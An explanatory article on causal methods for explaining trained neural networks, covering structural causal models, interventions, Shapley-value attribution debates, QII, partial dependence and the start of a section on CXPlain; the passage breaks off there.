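# Causal explanation of trained neural networks: interventions, structural causal models and CXPlain

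## Causal models, interventions, and a trained network seen as a causal model

A trained neural network turns an input, such as the recorded facts about a loan applicant, into an output, such as a credit score. A causal explanation of that output describes how it would change if some input, or some unit inside the network, had a different value. The explanation often consists of attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to the output. Most of the formal language comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose structural causal models and do-operator, from the 1990s, define exactly what "had a different value" means. Some methods don't use Pearl's framework. One example is CXPlain, published by Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen in 2019, which trains a second model to output attributions and relies on the economist Clive Granger's notion of causality,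 under which a cause is something that improves a prediction. Researchers also disagree about what to intervene on, what to replace the old value with, and whether "causal" refers to the model or to the world it makes predictions about.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables with equations that compute each variable's value from its direct causes and some outside factors. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define it by four components: the outside variables U, the inside variables V, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. That distribution is the only source of randomness. Once the values of U are set, the functions determine the values of V, provided no variable is among its own causes.

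A gas grill serves as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Three equations describe it:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob ranges from 0 (off) to 3 (high) and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other outside variables are 0 or 1. When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, every inside variable equals 3.

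The equations look like ordinary algebra, which doesn't distinguish cause from effect. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, then y = βx + u can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which reads as though the symptom caused the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright addressed this by drawing a diagram beside the equations, with arrows from causes to effects, as Pearl (2009) recounts in *Causal inference in statistics*. An arrow only allows for an influence, which may be large or small, so most of the diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, each of which means that there is no influence.

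An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, if somebody produces a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill, Flame = 1 replaces the equation for Flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. By contrast, somebody who only observed a low flame, with the igniter pressed, would conclude that the gas was low. The effects of an intervention run only forward along the arrows, and we can predict them only because each equation still holds when an intervention replaces another. Pearl calls such equations autonomous.

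Once the outside variables have a probability distribution, an intervention yields one too, P(Y | do(X = x)). The average causal effect (ACE) of moving X from x to x′ is the difference between two expected outcomes:

ACE = E[Y | do(X = x′)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]

Where X has many possible values, researchers may compare a single intervention with a baseline instead.

### Seeing, setting and adjusting

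An intervention sets a variable's value, whereas most data come from observing it. The observational conditional, P(Y | X = x), is the distribution of Y among the cases where X has the value x, with no equation replaced. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two dice. Let X be their sum and Y their difference. A player who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show a one, so the difference is certainly 0. If the player misreports the sum as 2, which amounts to do(X = 2), the dice don't change, and the difference is 0 with probability 1/6.

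The gap can even reverse the sign of an answer. In another of their examples, X is a drug, Y is survival and Z is hypertension. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and only they can develop hypertension. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mostly to patients with hypertension, so in the records 74% of treated patients survive against 32% of untreated ones, and the drug looks very effective. But 25% of patients would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did, so the average causal effect is −0.15.

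What spoils the comparison is that resistance influences survival and also, by way of hypertension, who gets the drug. Statisticians call this confounding. If somebody has measured a suitable set of variables Z, the backdoor adjustment formula removes it:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over the values z

The formula takes the outcome rate for each treatment within each stratum of Z, then averages these rates, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population. In the drug example, adjusting for hypertension alone is enough. Among patients with hypertension, all of the treated and 70% of the untreated survive. Among the rest, about 1.6% of the treated and 31% of the untreated survive. Weighting these rates by the 24% of patients with hypertension and the 76% without gives survival rates of 25% with treatment and 40% without. These are exactly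 the rates for treating everybody and nobody, obtained without running an experiment or measuring resistance.

Whether a set Z is suitable for adjustment depends on the diagram. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that Z contain no effect of X and that Z block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. A path is blocked if Z contains a variable on it with an arrow leaving that variable along the path, or if two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable that is outside Z and has no effects in Z. The second case is why adjusting for every available variable can be a mistake. Adjusting for a common effect can create an association between its causes. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once somebody reports that at least one came up tails, each toss carries information about the other.

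The diagram has to come from somewhere other than the data. According to Pearl, every causal conclusion from observation rests on some causal assumption that observation cannot test, however large the sample. More records reduce the influence of a Bayesian's prior about a parameter, but not the influence of a causal assumption. This is why the notion of identifiability is needed. A causal quantity is identifiable, under given assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data also give the same value for the quantity.

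### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns P(y | x), for instance how likely a disease is given a symptom. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), for instance whether a headache will go away if the patient takes aspirin. Counterfactuals concern past cases, for instance whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. They are written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

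Answers at a higher level settle questions at lower levels, but the reverse is not generally true. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all SCMs, complete data at one level leave some questions at the next level unanswered. Even a perfect randomised trial therefore cannot answer every third-level question. In the drug example, relatives of patients who died without the drug might want to know whether it would have saved them. The trial cannot answer this because it cannot include the same patients again, but the equations imply that about 2% of those patients would have lived with the drug.

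To calculate a counterfactual, we infer the outside factors from what happened, replace the equation for X, and solve the model again. For example, if y = βx + u and we observe x₀ and y₀, then u = y₀ − βx₀. With the same u, setting X = x₁ would have given the outcome y₀ + β(x₁ − x₀).

Many statisticians start from such quantities. In the potential-outcomes tradition, the value that Y would take in a given case under X = x is a primitive notion, whereas Pearl derives it from equations. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare potential outcomes, structural equations and causal graphs, and conclude that they often lead to compatible insights despite their differences in language and assumptions.

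### Direct and indirect effects

A cause may act through other variables. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses an old example about a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely. A trial measures the total effect, which combines the two routes and so varies with how likely the women in the trial were to become pregnant without the pill.

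One way to isolate the direct route is to set the intermediate variable M to a chosen value m and then vary X. This gives the controlled direct effect:

E[Y | do(X = x′), do(M = m)] − E[Y | do(X = x), do(M = m)]

Comparing cases that happen to share a value of M is no substitute for setting M by intervention. If an unrecorded factor influences both M and Y, selecting on M makes X correlate with that factor, and therefore with Y, even when X has no direct effect on Y.

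The natural direct effect holds M, in each case, at the value it would have had under X = x. In 1996, a US court put the test for employment discrimination in nearly these terms, asking whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The natural indirect effect instead keeps X at x and moves M to the value it would have had under x′.

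These quantities can differ in surprising ways. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, since without treatment the patient takes no aspirin and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect, with aspirin fixed at a real dose, is a full recovery. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which for this patient is 0 − (−1) = 1, a full recovery.

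Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine for a practical reason that Pearl credits to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. To hold a treated patient's aspirin at its untreated level, an experimenter has to know that level. This requires observing the same patient both with and without the treatment, but a trial with two randomised groups observes each patient in only one of these conditions.

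### A trained network as a causal model

A network doesn't have this difficulty, because anybody can run it twice on the same input. The units in a feedforward network are arranged in layers, and each unit computes its value from the previous layer, typically by applying a fixed function to a weighted sum. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the values in layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and the last layer is the output. This already has the form of a structural equation. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, gave a short proof that every feedforward network has a matching SCM in which the units are the inside variables, the layer functions are the equations, and outside factors act only on the input layer. They then eliminated the hidden units by substituting each layer's equations into the next, which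 left one equation for each output, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ).

Recurrent networks contain loops that feed values back into the network, so an analyst first has to lay the network out step by step in time. The analysis is more complicated when the output at one step becomes the input at the next, as when a network continues a sequence, because earlier inputs then affect later ones.

A fully specified SCM is far easier to obtain for a trained network than for a hospital or a labour market. Bareinboim and colleagues consider obtaining one "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings, and most of the theory of causal inference is about working with less. They remark in a footnote that anyone who did have the mechanisms could answer any causal question by simulating them. An engineer with a network's weights can do this, because the engineer has every equation and can override any of them by overwriting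 a number in memory. Given the input, nothing inside a deterministic network happens by chance, and no hidden common cause links two units. Counterfactuals are also easy to compute. The first step, working out the outside factors, is trivial when the input is on file, and the rest takes one more run.

Although interpretability researchers can have access to a network's equations, Joshi and colleagues complain that they often only observe the network and then write as if they had intervened. In their example, a language model refuses some requests. If the values in some layer predict refusal, that is an association, since an earlier layer might cause both. To support a claim about influence, a researcher has to replace those values, leave the remaining computation intact, and see whether refusals change.

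The weights do not specify the SCM's equations for the input layer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share causes. They defend this for images by noting that a person can paint one patch of a picture an odd colour without changing the neighbouring pixels. The assumption is much harder to defend for a form with boxes for age, job and income, at least if the boxes stand for facts about a person.

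### Three targets of intervention

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applicants, and one of its inputs records whether the applicant has a job. "Set the job variable to yes" could then describe three different interventions. A clerk could change the entry on the form, which alters the model's input but nothing in the applicant's life. The applicant could find work, which may also change other facts about them and, with those, other entries on the form. Or an engineer could leave the form alone and overwrite a unit inside the network, perhaps one whose value tracks employment.

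Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the first two by using one symbol for the true feature of the object and another for the value given to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but changing the form breaks the link between them. To predict the result of that change, the only causal knowledge an analyst needs is that the inputs cause the output. The output here is just the computed score, and raising it does not cause an applicant to repay a loan. Predicting what happens when the applicant finds work requires a causal model of applicants, whereas overwriting a unit requires only the network. Research on causal abstraction relies on interventions like overwriting units to look for a simpler causal model that matches a network under corresponding interventions.

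A model with two features shows that the choice of target matters. Let X1 be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let X2 equal X1 nine times in ten, and let the model be f = 10·X2. In the bank's case, X1 could be whether an applicant has a job and X2 whether they paid last year's bills on time. Out of 100 applicants, on average 45 have both, 45 have neither, 5 have only the job and 5 have only the paid bills.

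When we only observe X1, the expected score given X1 = 1 is 9, because 45 of the 50 applicants with a job have paid their bills. The expected score given X1 = 0 is 1. If the clerk instead sets the model's X1 input, no score changes, because X1 does not appear in the formula for f. The average is 5 whichever value the clerk enters. The adjustment formula, adjusting for the X2 input, gives the same result, since half of the applicants have X2 = 1 and score 10, and the other half score 0.

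The effect of setting X1 in the world depends on why jobs and paid bills go together. If X1 causes X2, through an equation that copies X1 into X2 nine times in ten and flips it otherwise, then do(X1 = 1) gives an expected score of 9 and do(X1 = 0) a score of 1, so the average causal effect is 8. Suppose instead that both have a common cause C, such as good health, with X1 equal to C and X2 equal to C nine times in ten. Intervening on X1 deletes the equation for X1. The equation for X2 does not contain X1, so the intervention does not change whether the bills get paid, and the effect is 0. Both SCMs produce the same 45, 45, 5 and 5 applicants, so the effect is unidentifiable from records of X1 and X2 alone, however many there are.

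| What happens to X1 | Expected output at X1 = 0 | Expected output at X1 = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees it | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Somebody sets the model's input | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Somebody sets it in the world, and X1 causes X2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Somebody sets it in the world, and a common cause links X1 and X2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As an example of an intervention inside the network, suppose f has a single hidden unit h, which copies X2, and outputs 10h. Setting h to 1 gives every applicant a score of 10, and setting it to 0 gives everyone a score of 0, whatever the form contains.

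### The Shapley formula

An average causal effect concerns one variable at a time. To divide a whole output among several features, many attribution methods borrow a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. It requires a value function v, a rule that assigns a number v(S) to every set S of features. In explanation, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known or set. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

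φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to a set that is already in place. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average of what i adds over all orders in which one could bring the features in.

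Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose v is 0 for the empty set, 2 for feature 1 alone, 6 for feature 2 alone and 10 for both. Feature 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Feature 2 adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7. The two values sum to 10, and Shapley values always sum to the difference between v for all the features and v for none.

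The formula works for any function v on sets, so Janzing and colleagues state it for an arbitrary function and treat the choice of v as a separate problem. In the bank's example, the value of the set {X1} for an applicant with X1 = 1 depends on what v describes. If v describes applicants observed to have a job, the value is 9. If v describes what happens when a clerk sets the model's input, as marginal Shapley values do, the value is 5. If v describes applicants who obtain a job through an intervention in the world, the value is 9 when jobs lead people to pay their bills and 5 when good health causes people both to have jobs and to pay their bills.

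## Setting a model's inputs and measuring the change in its output

Several methods treat the model as the whole system to be explained, with its inputs as causes and its output as their effect. If a clerk changes an entry on a loan application, the change affects the score only through the bank's model, so these methods don't consider how applicants' characteristics affect one another. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses gender. A correlation between gender and the model's decisions doesn't settle that, because the model might use something else that differs between men and women.

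### Quantitative input influence

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) illustrates the problem using the example of a moving company. Its hiring system receives each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability, which are correlated, and approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces the gender on every woman's record with a random value, the number of women approved doesn't change. When the analyst randomises weight-lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The system therefore rejects women because of their lifting scores, not the gender field. This matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

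Their measure, quantitative input influence (QII), generalises this experiment. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women approved, then replaces input i in every record with a random draw from that input's own distribution, independent of the other inputs, and calculates Q again:

ι(i) = Q(original records) − Q(records with input i replaced)

The random draw breaks the correlation between input i and the other inputs but preserves the correlations among the others. If the output doesn't depend on input i, the influence is zero, however strongly input i and the output correlate. Q can also be the decision about one person, or the gap between the approval rates of two groups. If Q is the probability that a person receives the decision they actually received, ι(i) is the probability that replacing input i changes that decision.

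To compare QII with correlation, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on US census data, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and on a survey of young Americans, to predict arrests. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression on the census data, removing gender reduced its influence from 0.036 to 0, as the definition of QII guarantees, but reduced its correlation with the predictions only from 0.218 to 0.215. The correlation changed about as little for the three other kinds of classifier, so an auditor with only the correlations could hardly have told which models received gender.

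Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. For somebody young and poor, replacing age or income alone makes no difference, although both matter. This situation is common in practice. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the census data, and for more than half of them, no input influenced the classification on its own. They therefore replaced sets of inputs together, drawing their values jointly, and used the Shapley formula to average what each input adds. For example, a classifier predicted a low income for a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344, though only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. He might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was responsible, but the largest contributions came from his marital status, his role in his household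 and his education.

### Partial dependence as backdoor adjustment

An analyst can also set an input to a chosen value in every record and average the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 as the partial dependence plot. For a model g, selected inputs S and remaining inputs C, its height is

g_S(x_S) = E[g(x_S, X_C)]

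where the expectation uses the distribution of X_C in the whole population, not among the cases with X_S = x_S. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, pointed out that this is exactly Pearl's backdoor adjustment formula, with all the other inputs as the adjustment set.

The formula can therefore describe an effect on the model's output or an effect in the world. Describing the effect on the output needs no further assumption, because the inputs determine the output. To describe an effect in the world, according to Zhao and Hastie, the model must predict well and the other inputs must satisfy the back-door criterion, so none of them can be an effect of the selected inputs. Judging whether the inputs meet the back-door criterion requires knowledge of the subject.

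Changing an input can change a model's prediction without having the same effect in the real world. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model had learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" on a record would lower the predicted risk, but this does not mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia. An engineer would still need to know how the change affects the prediction before anyone used the model to decide who can safely go home.

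Zhao and Hastie's main example concerns house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They trained three types of model and plotted the predicted price against the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The curves were roughly flat up to about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where predicted prices dropped. To interpret this as the effect of pollution on prices, they assumed that pollution causes none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. They left open whether the drop was causal or came from an unmeasured confounder.

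The assumption about the other inputs is implausible for distance from the main employment centres, because location influences crime rates and much else. Houses further out cost more in the raw data. When Zhao and Hastie varied the distance and held the other inputs at their recorded values, the predicted price fell as distance increased, with most of the fall very close to the city. They interpret this as a direct effect, meaning that people pay more for a house in the closer of two otherwise identical districts. The total effect of distance may still be positive, since moving a district outwards would also change its other attributes.

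### Average causal effects of a network's inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the same kind of intervention to neural networks. Their starting point is the network with its hidden layers eliminated, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ), and they define the attribution of input xᵢ at the value α as

ACE(α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values of α between the input's minimum and maximum, each equally likely. This uniform distribution suits an analyst who doesn't know which value somebody would set. An analyst who knows more can use another distribution or a single reference value. A positive ACE means that setting xᵢ to α produces a higher output, on average, than setting it to a random value in its range.

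Suppose f = x₁x₂ + x₁², where x₂ has a mean of 2 and interventions on x₁ are uniform on [0, 1]. Setting x₁ = α gives an expected output of 2α + α², which averages 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 over the interval. Subtracting this average gives an ACE of 3 − 4/3 = 5/3 at α = 1 and −4/3 at α = 0. Correlation between x₁ and x₂ in the data doesn't affect these values, because the intervention leaves the distribution of x₂ unchanged.

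An example from the paper shows a drawback of this definition. The function is y = ab, and the two inputs (a, b) are (3, 5) and (3, 100). Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method, adds up the output's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. With (2, 2) as the baseline, it attributes about 3.5 to a in the first case and about 51 in the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this as a bias, since a = 3 both times, and their ACE gives a the same attribution in both cases. However, raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. Averaging over b describes the model's general behaviour but hides this difference. The ACEs of all the inputs also need not sum to the output, whereas Shapley values do, up to a constant.

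The direct way to calculate E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] is to set xᵢ to α in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted something faster, so they approximated f by a second-order Taylor expansion around the mean input μ, in which the i-th entry equals α. Taking expectations removes the first-order terms and leaves

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₗ Hⱼₗ · Cov(xⱼ, xₗ)

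where H contains the second derivatives of f at μ. Because they assume that inputs don't cause one another, the means and covariances of the other inputs stay as they are in the training data, and one calculation of them serves for every intervention. The covariances that involve xᵢ become zero, since xᵢ is now a constant. In the example above, the only covariance left is the variance of x₂, and f has no second derivative in x₂ alone, so the formula gives f(α, 2) = 2α + α² exactly.

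H takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. They avoided computing it by splitting the covariance matrix into its principal directions and measuring the curvature of f along each one. To measure the curvature, they ran the network at the mean and at points slightly to either side. On a network with four hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, this reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

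The last step is to use Bayesian regression to fit a polynomial, called a causal regressor, to the expectations calculated at evenly spaced values of α. The polynomial's degree is the one that best accounts for these points. Integrating the polynomial over the input's range gives the baseline, and evaluating it gives the ACE at any value without running the network again. Where the fitted curve is uncertain, the analyst can calculate more points.

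In the paper's first experiment, a small network classified iris flowers by the dimensions of their petals and sepals. The causal regressors showed that low petal widths favoured one species, moderate widths another and high widths the third, in agreement with the thresholds of a decision tree trained on the same flowers. E[y | do(xᵢ = α)], calculated over the training data, is the height of Friedman's partial dependence plot at α, and the paper's ACE is that curve shifted to have an average of zero. Friedman's plot therefore gives the same global view of a network, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that no other attribution method does. They added a causal justification and an approximation that takes less computation.

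### Recurrent networks

Reusing the training data's means and covariances fails for a recurrent network whose output at one time step becomes its input at the next, because an intervention changes all later inputs. Here, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the input to α at time t in every training sequence, let the network generate the following steps, and calculate the means and covariances from these altered sequences. This again requires running the network on every sequence for every value of α. To limit the work, they look back only as far as earlier inputs still affect the output, which they judge from the output's derivatives.

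One test of the attributions used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, trained to classify sequences of at least ten numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 for one class and close to −1 for the other, and the rest were noise around zero. The trained GRU was 98.94% accurate. The causal attributions were positive for the first two numbers and zero for the third, which looked like a mistake because the third is just as informative. Integrated Gradients gave the third number a positive attribution.

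To find out which was right, the researchers replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. They concluded that the GRU never used the third number, so the zero was correct and correlations among the inputs had caused the error in Integrated Gradients.

The evidence favours that conclusion but is weaker than it looks, because all three numbers carry the same information. A network that used all of them might well keep its prediction when only one changed, just as the young and poor person's classification stayed the same when their age changed. Replacing the numbers in pairs would have been a better test. The same counts also fit poorly with the causal attributions, which were larger for the second number (0.72) than for the first (0.48), although replacing the first changed over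 200 times as many predictions. Integrated Gradients ranked the first number above the second, in line with the counts.

A further experiment used flight recordings published by NASA. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict a plane's trajectory and examined its prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. On one flight, the runway was slippery and the pilot couldn't brake in time. The attributions for this flight showed strong effects from the plane's sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier. They showed no particular structure for a normal flight, and Integrated Gradients didn't distinguish the two flights clearly. The researchers note that their result agrees with the official report on the incident. But that report describes what happened to the plane, and a network could predict the acceleration well without relying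 on the same factors. The experiment illustrates the method more than it tests it, because it covers only two flights and there was no independent knowledge of what the network computed.

### When the network isn't smooth

The Taylor expansion assumes that the network is a smooth function, but the iris network used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. A network made only of these units and weighted sums therefore has H = 0 almost everywhere. The correction term then disappears, and the estimate reduces to f(μ), the output from a single run on the average input.

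This approximation can be badly wrong. Let f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3), where x₂ is 0 or 3 with equal probability and x₁ ranges from 0 to 1. The output equals x₁ when x₂ is 3 and 0 when x₂ is 0, so the true expected output under do(x₁ = α) is α/2. The ACE at α = 1 is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The approximation uses the mean of x₂, which is 1.5, and max(0, α − 1.5) is 0 for every α in the range, so it gives x₁ no effect.

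Measuring the curvature with extra runs doesn't help, because their inputs differ from the mean input by about one part in a million, and a step that small almost never crosses a kink. A smooth final layer, such as one that converts scores into probabilities, would add some curvature, but the kinks in the hidden layers would still add none.

The paper's checks don't address this problem. One compares the fast estimate of the second-order term with its exact value, but not with the true average over the data. Another uses a network that generates images of digits, in which setting the variable for a digit produced positive effects on the pixels that make up that digit. The researchers calculated those averages directly by sampling, so the result supports their definition but not the Taylor formula. The iris results look sensible, and the error may have been small, but a direct average over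 the dataset's 150 flowers would have taken little computation and avoided this possible error.

### Why setting inputs leads to marginal expectations

The most influential use of such averages is in Shapley values. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a widely used software package that calculates Shapley values for a model's input features. They defined the value of a set of features as an observational conditional expectation, meaning the model's average output among cases where those features have the given values. This was hard to compute, so the software drew the missing features without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee justified this as an approximation that holds if the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

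Janzing and colleagues argued that these improvements made SHAP worse, because the supposed approximation had been the right quantity all along. An explanation should state how the inputs influence the output, so it should set the known inputs T by intervention. This changes nothing about the remaining inputs R, which keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. The result is the marginal expectation:

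E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

This is the value function behind marginal Shapley values. The Shapley version of QII gives the same numbers when its quantity of interest is the model's output for one person. QII measures how the output changes as inputs are randomised one after another, while marginal Shapley values measure how it changes as inputs are fixed one after another. Over all possible orders, these are the same steps in reverse. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that their ideas were already in Datta and colleagues' paper, at least implicitly.

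Their main example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where X₁ and X₂ are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. At the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 1/2. With conditional expectations, learning that X₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because it reveals that X₁ = 1. X₂ therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4, the same as that of X₁, even though f doesn't depend on x₂. With marginal expectations, X₂ adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0.

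This is consistent with the standard theorem that Shapley values give zero to a participant who contributes nothing, because the theorem concerns contributions to the value function, not to the model. Under conditional expectations, X₂ contributes to the value function because it carries information about X₁, and the Shapley formula gives X₂ a share of the credit for that information.

The bank's model from earlier, f = 10·X₂, gives a similar result when X₁ and X₂ agree nine times in ten. For an applicant with input (1, 1), the marginal value function is 5 for the empty set and {X₁}, and 10 for {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 0 for X₁ and 5 for X₂.

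Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi had raised an objection that also applies to marginal Shapley values. Let f = X₁ + X₂, where each feature is 1 or 2 and the probability of a 2 is p for X₁ and q for X₂. At the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. These differ whenever p and q do, although f depends on both features in the same way. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the attributions explain why an output differs from the average, and a feature with an unusual value accounts for more of that difference than one with a typical value.

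They also ran numerical tests with linear models, treating the correct attribution of feature j as its coefficient times the distance of xⱼ from its mean. They used simulated data with three and ten features, and smartphone recordings of human activity, from which they repeatedly picked four features at random and trained a model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs of each test, marginal Shapley values were closer to the correct attributions than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is algebraically equal to the attribution they treated as correct. The tests show that the two definitions give very different values on real data and that the software computes the marginal version accurately. The tests can't show which definition is better, because someone who prefers conditional expectations would reject this standard of correctness.

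The case for marginal expectations thus depends on the argument about interventions, which is sound if the question concerns the model's inputs. Its critics mostly ask a different question. Tom Heskes and colleagues, for instance, replied in 2020 that an explanation should also count the effects that features have on one another in the world. Another concern is that marginal expectations include inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the irrelevant-feature example.

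### Effects that pass through other inputs

An ordinary network has no connections from one input to another, so no input can affect the output through another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) set out to capture such indirect effects in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*. In their example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education, and both influence job role. On one view of fairness, it is acceptable for status to affect income through education and job role, but not directly. Checking this requires separating the direct effect from the indirect ones.

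Their solution was to add connections among the network's inputs that follow a known causal diagram, or as much of it as anyone knows. They assume that no hidden factor confounds the variables. Each round of training has two phases. The network first learns from the recorded inputs as usual, with the new connections frozen. It then uses the causes in the diagram to compute the inputs they affect, and all its weights adjust together, with a penalty for computed inputs that differ from the recorded ones. After training, setting status changes the network's values for education and job, and the researchers can calculate direct and indirect effects.

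Reddy and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data in which one variable influenced the outcome only through others. The error in that variable's estimated total effect was 0.04, compared with 0.09 for Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method. When Reddy and colleagues removed the variable's connections to other inputs, their method's error rose to 0.08. On a dataset about cars' fuel consumption, the average error was 0.07 for their method and 0.09 for Chattopadhyay and colleagues', but Reddy and colleagues had drawn the causal diagram for this dataset themselves and checked its arrows by asking the language model GPT-3.5.

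These comparisons judge the earlier method by effects in the data-generating process, but it estimates effects in the trained network. A network without connections among its inputs has no indirect effects, so reporting none is accurate. The new method produces a different network whose effects resemble those in the world, so a bank can't use it to learn how its existing model arrives at its scores.

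### Which questions this approach answers

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider marginal Shapley values the natural choice for debugging a model, discovering its mechanism, and causal reasoning where someone could change each feature independently. They recommend conditional Shapley values for measuring how informative a feature is in the population as it stands. The two agree when features are independent, which is rare. They also report the opposing view of Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland, who preferred conditional values for managing risk because marginal ones can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

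The entries on an application form can always change independently, but the facts they record about the applicant rarely can. Whether marginal Shapley values are appropriate therefore depends less on how correlated the features are than on whether someone is asking about the effect of changing the entries or of changing the facts.

However, the inputs must be meaningful to people. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises causal methods that explain an image classifier in terms of pixels, because people learn little from pixels about how they might change the classifier's behaviour. Larger features, such as whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, would be more useful. But no single pixel records the size of the heart. Other parts of the image may vary with it and also affect the output, so confounding is again a problem even though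 the analyst can set every pixel.

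## CXPlain: training a second model to estimate how much each feature helps a prediction

CXPlain measures how much an input feature changes a model's error, whereas the methods in the previous section measure how much it changes the model's output. A feature gets a high score if the model's prediction is closer to the right answer with the feature than without it. A second model then learns to estimate these scores for new cases.

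### Granger's definition and a model's inputs

Granger (1969) defined X as a cause of Y if we can predict Y better with all the available information than with all of it except X. Schwab and Karlen (2019) adopt this definition in *CXPlain* and list its two assumptions: the available variables include everything relevant, and the cause comes before the effect in time.

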